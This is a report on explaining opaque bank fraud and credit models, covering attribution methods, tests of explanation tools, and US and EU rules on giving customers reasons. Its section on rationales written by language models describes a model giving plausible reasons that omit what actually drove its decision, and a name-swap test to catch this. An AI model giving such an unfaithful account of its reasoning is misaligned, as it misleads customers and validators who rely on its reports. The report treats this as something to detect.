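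A counterfactual search looks for the closest payment to the real one that falls on the other side of the threshold. It might show that the bank would have approved the same purchase from a device the customer had used before. Counterfactual search is the only one of the four methods that explains the decision directly, since the others explain the score without using the threshold.

| Method | What the developer must choose as a starting point | What happens with correlated inputs |
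|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A baseline payment, or a sample of payments | The method either scores unrealistic payments or has to estimate which values go together |
| LIME | A way to alter payments, and how close a copy must be to count | Altering inputs separately creates unrealistic copies |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline payment | The straight line can pass through unrealistic payments |
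| Counterfactual search | A measure of distance, and which inputs may change | The suggested change may be impossible unless other inputs change with it |

#### Choosing a baseline

A baseline should represent the absence of anything noteworthy, which can be hard to achieve. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, suggests a black image for pictures and an embedding of zeros for text. A payment of £0 may not be a neutral baseline for a fraud model, which could score it as suspicious because thieves often test stolen cards with tiny payments.

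*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends averaging attributions calculated against many real baselines, at least for the version of Shapley values that ignores correlations between inputs. Comparing with a single average payment gives the same answer for a linear model, but may not for a neural network. An average payment can also be unrealistic, such as one made from a device that is 2% new.

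The choice of sample still matters. Comparing the purchase of a wedding ring with all card payments will make the amount look important, while comparing it with other purchases from jewellers may shift most of the credit to the new device. Both explanations are legitimate, but an analyst needs to know which comparison the software made.

#### Correlated inputs

Suppose new devices and foreign internet addresses usually occur together because people buy phones before they travel. A method that ignores this correlation will have the model score many payments of a kind that hardly ever happens, and those scores may be erratic. But a method that accounts for it can attribute part of the score to an input the model doesn't use.

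Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model whose output is y², so a second input, x, has no effect. In their data, x equals 5 only in the rare case where y also equals 5. Learning that x is 5 therefore reveals the output, and the method divides the credit equally, giving each input 11.25 points. They found the same problem in a small model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the method gave all seven some credit.

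A bank that had removed nationality from its model could be alarmed to find nationality in such an explanation. The model wouldn't be using nationality, but it might be using something correlated with it. An investigator looking for proxies might want to know that, but an engineer looking for a bug would be misled.

Accounting for correlations also requires a good estimate of which values occur together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the true pattern is usually unknown. The paper's approach uses foundation models for tables of data, so a bank that adopted it would be using a second opaque model to help explain the first.

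### Two models with the same attributions

For example, two simple fraud models could each flag a payment by giving it a score of 1. The "and" model flags a payment only if the amount is high and the device is new. The "or" model flags it if either is true.

| Amount | Device | "And" model | "Or" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Known | 0 | 0 |
| High | Known | 0 | 1 |
| Low | New | 0 | 1 |
| High | New | 1 | 1 |

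A customer makes a large payment from a new device, and both models flag it. The baseline is a small payment from a known device. In the "and" model, whichever input is switched first adds nothing, and the second adds 1. In the "or" model, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input gets one half in both models.

The attributions are identical, but the customer would need to make different changes to clear the payment. Under the "and" model, either a smaller amount or a familiar device would be enough, while the "or" model would require both. A customer who read "device: 50%" and switched only to a familiar phone would therefore clear the payment only under the "and" model.

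Integrated gradients has the same problem. A smooth version of the "and" model is a × d, and one of the "or" model is a + d − a × d, where a is the amount and d is the device. Along the line from the baseline to the payment, the sensitivity to the amount rises from 0 to 1 in the "and" model and falls from 1 to 0 in the "or" model, so it averages one half in both.

LIME's answer depends on how close a copy must be to the original to count. If all four combinations count equally, each input gets one half under both models. If only the original and the two copies with a single change count, each input gets 1 under the "and" model and 0 under the "or" model. The zeros are correct in that no single change would clear the payment, but an analyst could easily conclude that the amount and the device had nothing to do with the flag.

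A counterfactual search does distinguish the two models. For the "and" model it returns two options, each changing one input, and for the "or" model it returns a single option that changes both. With only two inputs, an analyst could also read the four scores in the table. With twenty inputs, there are 190 pairs to examine, plus the groups of three or more.

Changing the baseline also changes the attributions. If the baseline is a small payment from a *new* device, the amount gets all the credit under the "and" model. Neither input gets any credit under the "or" model, because that model would have flagged the baseline too.

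One weakness of counterfactuals is that there can be far too many of them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a common opaque model and found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit dataset, which describes each borrower with 20 inputs. A lender would have to choose which one to mention, and no mathematical rule settles whether a smaller loan is a "closer" change than a longer time at the same address.

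### Explaining a score based on a long history

A transaction foundation model takes in a long history of tokens instead of two inputs, so an analyst has to decide what to attribute the score to.

With integrated gradients, an analyst can calculate how much each number in a token's embedding contributes to a score. These contributions mean nothing separately, but their total for the token can be useful. The analyst can then add up the token totals to get one number for each past payment, or for a field such as the amount band.

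The calculation has to start from the first embeddings, before the later layers blend the payments. The weights that a transformer uses for this blending don't show how much a payment affected the score, because a payment can get a large weight and still contribute nothing that the final layers use.

The other approach is to delete past payments and see how the score changes. Suppose a card payment follows two refusals and scores 0.91. Deleting either refusal lowers the score to 0.90, and deleting both lowers it to 0.20. Deleting one at a time suggests that each refusal added only 0.01, although together they added 0.71. Shapley values handle this better by averaging what a refusal adds when the other is absent (0.70) and when it is present (0.01), which gives each refusal about 0.36.

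Deleting a payment also lengthens the gap between the payments around it, and the network may never have been trained on histories with missing payments. Revolut's PRAGMA should handle this relatively well, because its training hid whole events at random. In Ant's model, the user, the card and the device each have their own history, so the same past payment could appear in all three, and an analyst would have to delete every copy.

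Some inputs are harder to explain this way. Ant computes its graph embeddings in advance, so a simple attribution could show that a customer's links to other users added 0.15 to the score, but not which links. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* describes a way to pass attributions back through one model to the inputs of another, which could in principle work through the graph encoder. The bank might then have a privacy problem, because the explanation could reveal that another customer is under suspicion.

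Even a perfect attribution to past payments only partly explains a score. An analyst may learn that the two refusals contributed 0.71, but not whether the network reacted to the refusals themselves, the short time between them or the shared internet address. The analyst can test each possibility by altering the history, for example by moving the refusals back a month. These tests lead to a better-supported guess about this payment, but they don't reveal the network's general rule, if it has one.

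### Tests of explanations on credit data

The most useful test of explanation tools on financial data comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation. The researchers built credit models from US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. They treated 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default exceeded 10% as rejected. Five companies supplied tools that named the four inputs most responsible for each rejection, and the researchers added four open-source versions.

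Nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network's prediction, so the study tested the tools indirectly. For each rejected applicant, the researchers found another who was as similar as possible on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the rejection, the model should usually reject that other applicant too. The researchers also changed the four inputs in the rejected applicant's favour and checked how often the model then approved the application. For comparison, they ran both tests with four random inputs.

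| Tool, on the complex models | Lookalikes approved (lower is better) | Applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) | Inputs in common between two tools of this type, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by largest positive value | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| All SHAP tools | 9% | 11% | 1.3 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | Not reported |

The better SHAP tools clearly beat chance, while LIME barely did. LIME did better on a simple logistic regression, where 18% of lookalikes were approved, compared with 27% for random inputs. This makes sense because LIME approximates the model with a weighted sum, and logistic regression is already close to one.

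Part of LIME's poor result may come from how the tools ranked inputs. The best SHAP tools picked the inputs that raised the applicant's risk the most. Others picked the inputs with the largest effect in either direction, which can produce a list that gives a long record of paying on time as a reason for rejection. Two of the three LIME tools and two of the six SHAP tools ranked inputs this way. The study's averages imply that about a fifth of those two SHAP tools' lookalikes were approved. A lender could therefore choose a good method and still get poor explanations because of a small error in the code that ranks inputs.

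The 13% figure is low even for the best group. Changing four inputs rarely reversed a decision, partly because each of several hundred inputs has a small effect. Blattner and colleagues also changed the inputs without adjusting related ones, whereas a borrower who pays down a credit card improves several at once. They warn against treating a named input as the sole cause when many others are closely correlated with it.

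Correlation between inputs also explains some of the disagreement between tools. For example, one tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When the researchers grouped inputs into 14 broad types, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the overlap between the best SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.3 out of 4. Using broad groups would thus make explanations more consistent but less detailed.

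The choice of credit model made a bigger difference. When the researchers applied the better SHAP tools to the boosted trees and then to the complex neural network, the four reasons for rejecting the same applicant overlapped by only 30%. Two models can reject the same person for different reasons, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault in the tools. An explanation therefore describes one model's behaviour and shouldn't be taken as a fact about the applicant's finances.

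The study has limits that matter for payment models. Its credit models were less refined than those lenders use, the data provider hid some input names, and no model processed a sequence of payments. The tests can rank tools against each other and against chance, but they can't show that any tool found the most important inputs. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth helped fund the study.

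#### Stability and disagreement

Other experiments are less reassuring. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. On this view, some disagreement is unavoidable, and a firm that picks a method also picks which requirements to give up.

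Explanations can also change when the data barely does. In their diabetes model, Sundararajan and Najmi calculated Shapley values from the training records that matched the patient exactly on the known inputs. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten inputs got identical credit, because every value had become unique and any one input was enough to single out the patient. Payment data, with amounts in pence and times in seconds, would be prone to the same failure. Grouping similar values together helps, but someone has to decide how close values must be to be grouped.

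Bordt and colleagues tested whether explanations still hold when the model changes. They used boosted trees to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit data, then tried them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half still worked. If a lender replaced its model, most of its old advice to customers could become wrong.

Their most worrying result came from comparing two classifiers of the same kind. One was trained to detect breast cancer and did so with 96% accuracy, while the other was trained on random labels, yet the SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP was working correctly, since it attributes whatever a model computes, sensible or not. So a reasonable-looking explanation is very weak evidence that a model is any good.

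Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A bank could adopt the idea by storing the baseline, sample, software version and treatment of correlated inputs with every explanation. It can also test explanations of its own model against chance, as FinRegLab did. If deleting the five past payments that a tool identifies lowers the score no more than deleting five at random, the bank should stop using the tool.

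### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations work only when the people giving and receiving them have the same goal. A developer who uses SHAP to find a bug wants the truth about the model, but a lender that has rejected an applicant may prefer an explanation that is hard to dispute. The paper calls the lender's situation adversarial.

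An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true. But the paper argues that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so a lender can pick from many plausible explanations without lying. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the sample of people used for comparison. It also chooses the model, and equally accurate models may produce different explanations. In one of the paper's toy examples, comparing an applicant with their own group instead of with everyone shifted almost all the attributed influence from one input to another.

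Bordt and colleagues argue that having an outside examiner check the explanations doesn't solve the problem. To confirm that the explanations match the model, the examiner would have to be able to submit cases to it, and could then test it directly for discrimination and ignore the explanations. Firms can also manipulate explanations to make a model look better than it is. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society isn't willing to leave the firm any discretion, the only option is to forbid the opaque model and require an interpretable one or some other constrained design.

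FinRegLab's results are a partial answer. If some tools beat random inputs by a wide margin and others don't, an examiner can reject the bad ones, which limits the lender's choice. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can exclude unreasonable methods, but deny that tests can identify the correct one among the rest. The companies in FinRegLab's study were also trying to do well, and a lender in a dispute may not be.

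A supervisor could further limit the lender's discretion by fixing the method, settings and comparison sample before any dispute arises. Of the four choices, the lender would then keep only the choice of model. Using that choice to influence explanations would be expensive and clumsy, because the lender also needs the model to predict defaults.

The argument also seems too strong for simple factual errors. Suppose a bank tells a customer that it blocked a payment because the phone was new, but the customer has owned it for three years. The explanation may be incomplete, and the bank may have picked it from a hundred others, but it still exposes a mistake that the customer can prove. Direct tests of the model wouldn't have found the mistake, because it was in one customer's record, and customers can't run such tests anyway.

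But Bordt and colleagues are persuasive about discrimination. A bank has no reason to choose an explanation that reveals bias, and validators should compare error rates across groups, which gives much stronger evidence than many individual explanations. A supervisor shouldn't accept the reasons a lender gives an applicant as proof that the model is fair, whatever the law requires the lender to disclose. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they didn't claim that such models would solve everything, and they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposing interests.

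### Looking inside the network

Post hoc methods mostly study a network's inputs and outputs. Another approach is to examine the numbers inside the network. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small model fitted to the network's embeddings. A validator can use one to look for proxies.

A probe can show that a customer's embedding records two recent refusals, but not whether the fraud score depends on them. To test that, a researcher has to change the embedding, for example by copying part of the embedding of a customer with two refusals into that of a customer with none. If the score jumps, the copied part affects it. If it doesn't, the network may carry the information without using it for this task, which is quite likely in a foundation model that serves many tasks.

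Researchers also try to break an embedding into more readable parts. They train a second network to rewrite each embedding as a sum

e ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ

where each d is a fixed pattern from a large dictionary and nearly all the c's are zero for any one customer. An analyst then looks at the customers for whom, say, c₈₁₂ is large. If nearly all of them tried several cards in a few minutes, the analyst might label the pattern "switching cards after a refusal" and check whether removing it lowers the score. This could eventually give the kind of reason that attributions can't, since it describes what the network detected and not only which payments mattered.

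Published attempts on financial models seem to be at an early stage. Ant's map of payment histories, for example, shows types of history but doesn't explain single scores. The dictionary method's labels are people's guesses, and some patterns get no convincing label. The sum of the patterns also only approximates the embedding, so it could leave out whatever pushed a payment over the threshold.

### Rationales written by language models

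A bank can also ask a language model to explain a decision in plain English. The explanation is often far easier to read than a chart of Shapley values, but it doesn't necessarily describe how the decision was made.

In the simplest arrangement, a fraud network scores the payment and a language model, which has no access to the network's calculations, writes the explanation. The language model may write that the score was high because the purchase was large and made at 3 a.m., since these are common signs of fraud in the text it learned from. The fraud network may have ignored the hour. A bank can reduce this risk by giving the language model the attributions and checking its text against them, but the explanation is then only as good as the attributions.

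The problem is less obvious when the language model makes the decision itself. Its answer comes from billions of calculations, and it generates its rationale the same way, one piece of text at a time. Training rewards text that people find likely or helpful, but it can't reward an accurate account of the calculations unless somebody has found a way to check the text against them. Asking for the reasoning before the answer may improve the answer, but details in the request that never appear in the reasoning can still influence the model.

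A validator can test for such omissions by changing one detail. Suppose a language model recommends holding a transfer and cites only the transfer's size. The validator changes only the customer's name, and the model now recommends releasing the transfer. If this happens consistently over many runs, the name affects the decision, and the rationale has left out a cause. The test is less reliable for checking whether a cited reason mattered. If changing the size has no effect, the size may have played no part in the decision, or another reason may have been sufficient, as in the "or" model.

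These errors are harder to catch when the rationale is well written, because it looks finished, whereas an analyst who sees "feature 317: 0.04" knows that it needs interpretation. A bank should therefore store such a rationale as model-generated text, and keep the inputs, the score and the threshold as the actual record of the decision.

### Project Noor

Supervisors would like their own tools for this work. In Project Noor, the BIS Innovation Hub's Hong Kong centre is trying to build some with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the UK's FCA and the Saudi Central Bank. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025), supervisors would use the prototype to check how transparent, fair and robust a bank's model is. HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) describes it as a prototype for auditing AI models.

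Noor doesn't appear to have produced a public tool or test results yet. The project page, last updated in August 2025, lists it as ongoing and doesn't link to a prototype. The Standard's *HKMA launches agentic finance panel and AI project Noor as green investments* reports that the prototype is due "early next year", which probably means early 2027.

Noor could weaken one of Bordt and colleagues' objections, because the supervisor, not the bank, would choose the explanation method, the baseline and the comparison sample. The explanations themselves would still be ambiguous. The BIS Innovation Hub says that banks will remain responsible for explaining their models, and that Noor is meant to give supervisors methods and benchmarks but not to set definitive standards. A benchmark on payment histories would be especially valuable, since FinRegLab's tests didn't cover them.

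## Giving reasons to the customer

A bank may use an opaque model's score when it refuses a loan, blocks a card payment or closes an account on suspicion of money laundering. The customer's right to an explanation is very different in each case.

| Customer | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a loan | The specific principal reasons | On request, an explanation of how the lender or credit agency used their data, if the decision was automated |
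| Payment blocked | Usually no legal right to a reason | Notice of the refusal and, if possible, the reason |
| Account closed on suspicion of laundering | Nothing that would reveal a report to the authorities | Nothing that would reveal a report or an investigation |

### A refused loan in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain any "adverse action", such as refusing credit, closing a credit account, worsening its terms or declining to raise its limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. An adverse action notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

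The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, even though that threshold may be the only part of the decision the lender fully understands.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

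When a lender uses both a model and human underwriters, the reasons it gives must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the loan is refused on the model's score alone, the notice lists factors the model scored. If the score falls in a middle range and an underwriter then refuses the loan, the notice gives reasons from both stages. If a hand-written rule rejects everyone with a past bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. The lender therefore has to record which part of its system led to each refusal.

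A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relies on a credit report. The lender must then disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if recent credit checks are among them). These factors explain the credit agency's score rather than the lender's decision, so listing them doesn't satisfy ECOA.

#### The withdrawn circulars

In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

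In a second circular, from 2023, the CFPB addressed the checklists of reasons on its sample forms. It warned that a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped probably couldn't give only "purchasing history" as the reason, and would need to include details such as the type of shop.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents that the agency said it would not enforce or rely on while it reviewed them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

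Lenders must still give reasons because the duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The commentary's rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors scored was still on the CFPB's website in August 2026. A lender that sends reasons it can't verify is still taking a legal risk. But it no longer has the regulator's clearest statement on how the duty applies to a neural network, particularly the warning about post hoc explanations.

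#### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives 21 July as the effective date. The main change concerns disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the test for such effects and now holds that ECOA doesn't recognise liability for them. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The agency's summary doesn't mention adverse action notices.

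A lender whose network refuses one ethnic group more often therefore faces less risk under ECOA if nobody can show that it meant to discriminate. It still can't deliberately use a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for ethnicity, because that would count as intentional discrimination (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

These changes may not last. Fair-lending groups and two companies sued in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

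### From attributions to a notice

Suppose an opaque model gives a loan applicant 170 points, and the lender approves anyone with 200 or more. To find the reasons for the denial, the lender calculates Shapley values for groups of related inputs, which requires choosing whom to compare the applicant with.

The commentary accepts two comparison groups: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. In this invented example, the first group averages 204 points and the second 250. The table shows how many points the applicant lost on each group of inputs.

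| Inputs | Compared with those who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 32 |
| Missed payments | 4 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 16 |
| Recent credit applications | 12 | 11 |
| Income relative to repayments | −20 (a gain) | −7 (a gain) |
| Total | 34 | 80 |

If the notice lists three reasons, the first comparison gives card balances, length of history and recent applications. The second gives card balances, missed payments and length of history. Each list is accurate for the comparison used. Missed payments are not on the first list because they hardly distinguish this applicant from people who only just pass, who have often missed payments too.

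The CFPB wrote these methods for systems that score each factor separately, as a scorecard does. It also accepts other methods with "substantially similar" results. A lender that uses Shapley values on a neural network would have to show that the results meet this standard, since the network has no separate factor scores to compare them with.

Grouping can also change the reasons. Suppose the 28 points for missed payments come from four inputs: payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and the time since the last late payment. If these lower the score by 10, 8, 6 and 4 points and the lender ranks every input separately, none is in the top three. Recent applications, at 11 points, would be listed instead. The notice would then omit the second-largest reason for the refusal, although under the commentary a lender may not leave out a principal reason. But groups can be too broad. If the lender put everything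 except income under "credit record", the applicant would learn almost nothing from that single reason.

The lender next turns each group into a stock phrase, called a reason code. Using the second comparison, the main part of the notice might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a $5,000 loan. Our principal reasons are that your card balances are high compared with your limits, you have missed payments on other accounts, and your credit history is short. We based our decision partly on a report from the credit agency named below. The agency did not make the decision. You can ask it for a free copy of your report and dispute anything that is wrong.

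A full notice would also name the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, state that ECOA bans discrimination, and give the credit score information. The lender must check that each reason code matches the right input, because a wrong match would make the notice false even if the attributions were perfect. The lender also can't choose the closest reason on a sample form when the actual reason isn't listed.

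This step is much harder for a transaction foundation model. A lender can't write "embedding term 317" in a notice. It could attribute the score to past payments and group them under a description, perhaps "frequent cash withdrawals on a credit card". But it can't be confident that this reason is accurate unless it can find out what about the withdrawals affected the score.

#### Accurate reasons that don't help

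The notice above could be accurate and still not tell the applicant how to get a loan. She can't lengthen her credit history except by waiting. Even if the points added up, cutting her card balances to the level of someone who barely passed would raise her score to only 190. If she also waited for her recent applications to stop counting against her, she would reach about 202, enough for approval, but the notice doesn't mention those applications.

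With a real network, the points don't simply add up. In FinRegLab's tests, improving the named inputs rarely reversed a refusal. A lender should therefore not imply that an applicant who fixes the listed problems will be approved.

The notice is more useful for correcting mistakes. If it lists missed payments as a reason and the applicant has never missed one, she can ask the credit agency to correct her record.

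### Automated credit decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

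Under Article 15, someone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Firms must also provide such information when they collect the data, but a refused applicant who wants an explanation of their own case normally has to request it.

#### SCHUFA

These rights left a gap when one company produced a credit score and another refused the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer refused credit because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know the logic behind the score and to have data erased.

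The National Law Review reports that the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. Had the Court accepted this argument, the agency could have said that it had made no decision, and the lender that it didn't know how the score worked.

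Under the ruling, a firm that sells credit scores from an opaque model may owe applicants an explanation too, if the companies that buy its scores nearly always follow them. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the Court didn't settle how detailed this explanation must be.

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It claimed that a trade secret protected the rest.

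An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the result.

The CJEU instead required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form CK could understand. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank therefore can't meet the duty by handing over a network's weights. Nor can it refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the model is too complex.

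The Court suggested that an Austrian court could find an explanation clear enough if it showed CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which could have shown the US applicant above that lower balances and fewer recent applications would together be enough. But the Court didn't say how a firm should choose among the many possible counterfactuals.

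The word "actually" is also a problem for firms that rely on post hoc explanations, because an explanation that is easy to understand but doesn't match the model would fail the Court's test. The Court didn't discuss in its judgment how to check for a mismatch when nobody can interpret the model.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a firm that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides case by case how much the customer may see. The court also found that Austria's law was incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

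This procedure works well for a secret scorecard, which a judge can read in private, but a judge would need an expert to test a neural network.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR rules discussed above apply only to solely automated decisions, so they may not apply when an underwriter looks at a score and then makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It lets a person ask the firm using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

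Article 86 helps only the customer refused a loan, because the uses that affect the other two customers aren't on the Act's high-risk list. Its right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so the GDPR still governs fully automated refusals.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring, but the later of two possible dates seems more likely. The original date was 2 August 2026, and the EU has postponed the Act's duties for credit scoring to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that the right may already apply. However, the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and the classification rule is in the postponed chapter. A lender would still be safer preparing explanations now.

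### A blocked payment

The customer whose ring purchase the bank blocked has much weaker rights. In the United States, Regulation B generally doesn't treat a refusal to authorise a purchase at the till as an adverse action, and a debit card payment isn't credit. But if the bank later closes her credit card account or cuts its limit, it usually has to give reasons.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires a firm that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, "if possible", to give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. The law sometimes forbids this disclosure. British rules are similar. A bank with an opaque model might argue that giving a reason isn't possible, but it could at least tell the customer that its fraud system stopped the payment.

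She might also rely on the GDPR, but the blocked purchase would have to affect her about as significantly as a legal decision would. One declined card payment often won't if she can pay another way, though repeated blocks that stop someone from paying rent could. A small sum may not rule out a claim, since CK's case concerned a contract for only €10 a month, but the Court wasn't asked how serious the effect had to be.

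The customer with the ring needs an attribution less than she needs a quick way to prove that she made the payment. If the bank asked her to confirm the purchase in its app, the payment could go through within seconds. A detailed reason could help a thief, who would learn that a smaller amount or a familiar device might have worked.

### An account closed on suspicion of laundering

The third customer may get no reason. Rules against "tipping off" prohibit a bank from telling a suspect that it has reported them, because a launderer who knew could move the money or destroy evidence.

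US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction as suspicious. In Britain, bank staff who reveal a report can go to prison if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. EU law goes further in one respect by forbidding banks to reveal that they are analysing, or may analyse, a customer for possible money laundering. The ban can therefore apply as soon as a model flags an account, before an investigator has decided whether to file a report.

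The rules allow some explanations for closing an account. A bank can probably say that the customer failed to provide an identity document it had asked for, if this is true and doesn't point to an investigation. But it shouldn't invent a harmless reason. Banks often use vague phrases such as "outside our risk appetite", which leave an honest customer with nothing to correct.

Since April 2026, British payment firms have had to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they end new account contracts, with exceptions for suspected crime. The GDPR doesn't guarantee customers under suspicion an explanation either, because it lets governments restrict the right of access by law. People need not be told about such a restriction if telling them would defeat its purpose.

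A bank must still keep its own record of why the model flagged the customer and why staff closed the account. It should limit who can see this record, since a call-centre worker who reads out "unusual transfers to three new accounts" may tip off the customer. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests a partial remedy for wrongly suspected customers, in which an independent body sees the file and can order a correction without revealing the reason. This would work only if the body could question the model's output, not just confirm that an alert existed.

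### Whether customers understand and use notices

Much of the law is based on the assumption that notices help people, but the official texts contain little evidence that they do. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB relied on court rulings and a 1976 Senate report when it said that reasons help consumers improve their credit or correct mistakes. The CFPB cites no test with applicants to support the commentary's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, though that view may be right.

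A customer may have to pursue an explanation for longer than most people would. In CK, a customer was refused a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her adequate information, but more than five years later she was still in court trying to enforce that decision.

The CFPB's May 2026 rule on small-business lending dropped the requirement for lenders to report why they refused applications. This may make it harder for researchers to check whether lenders give similar firms different reasons, or give almost everyone the same one.

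To find out whether its notices work, a lender could randomly send refused applicants either its usual notice or one that adds a tested counterfactual, then ask them why they think it refused the loan and what they plan to change. Over the next year, it could compare how many people in each group corrected an error, applied again and got a loan. The longer notice might make people feel better informed without helping them borrow, so the lender should judge it by those outcomes as well as by whether applicants liked it.

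## People who review the model's alerts

An analyst usually reviews the model's alert before a bank reports a customer for suspected money laundering or closes the account. Analysts also decide on payments that a fraud model scores too high to approve automatically but too low to refuse.

### What an analyst does with an alert

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts review payments at a large online retailer. The retailer's model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. Software approves those below 500 (82.1% of payments) and refuses those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the ones in between. They see the score, the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the payment, refuse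 it or pass it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

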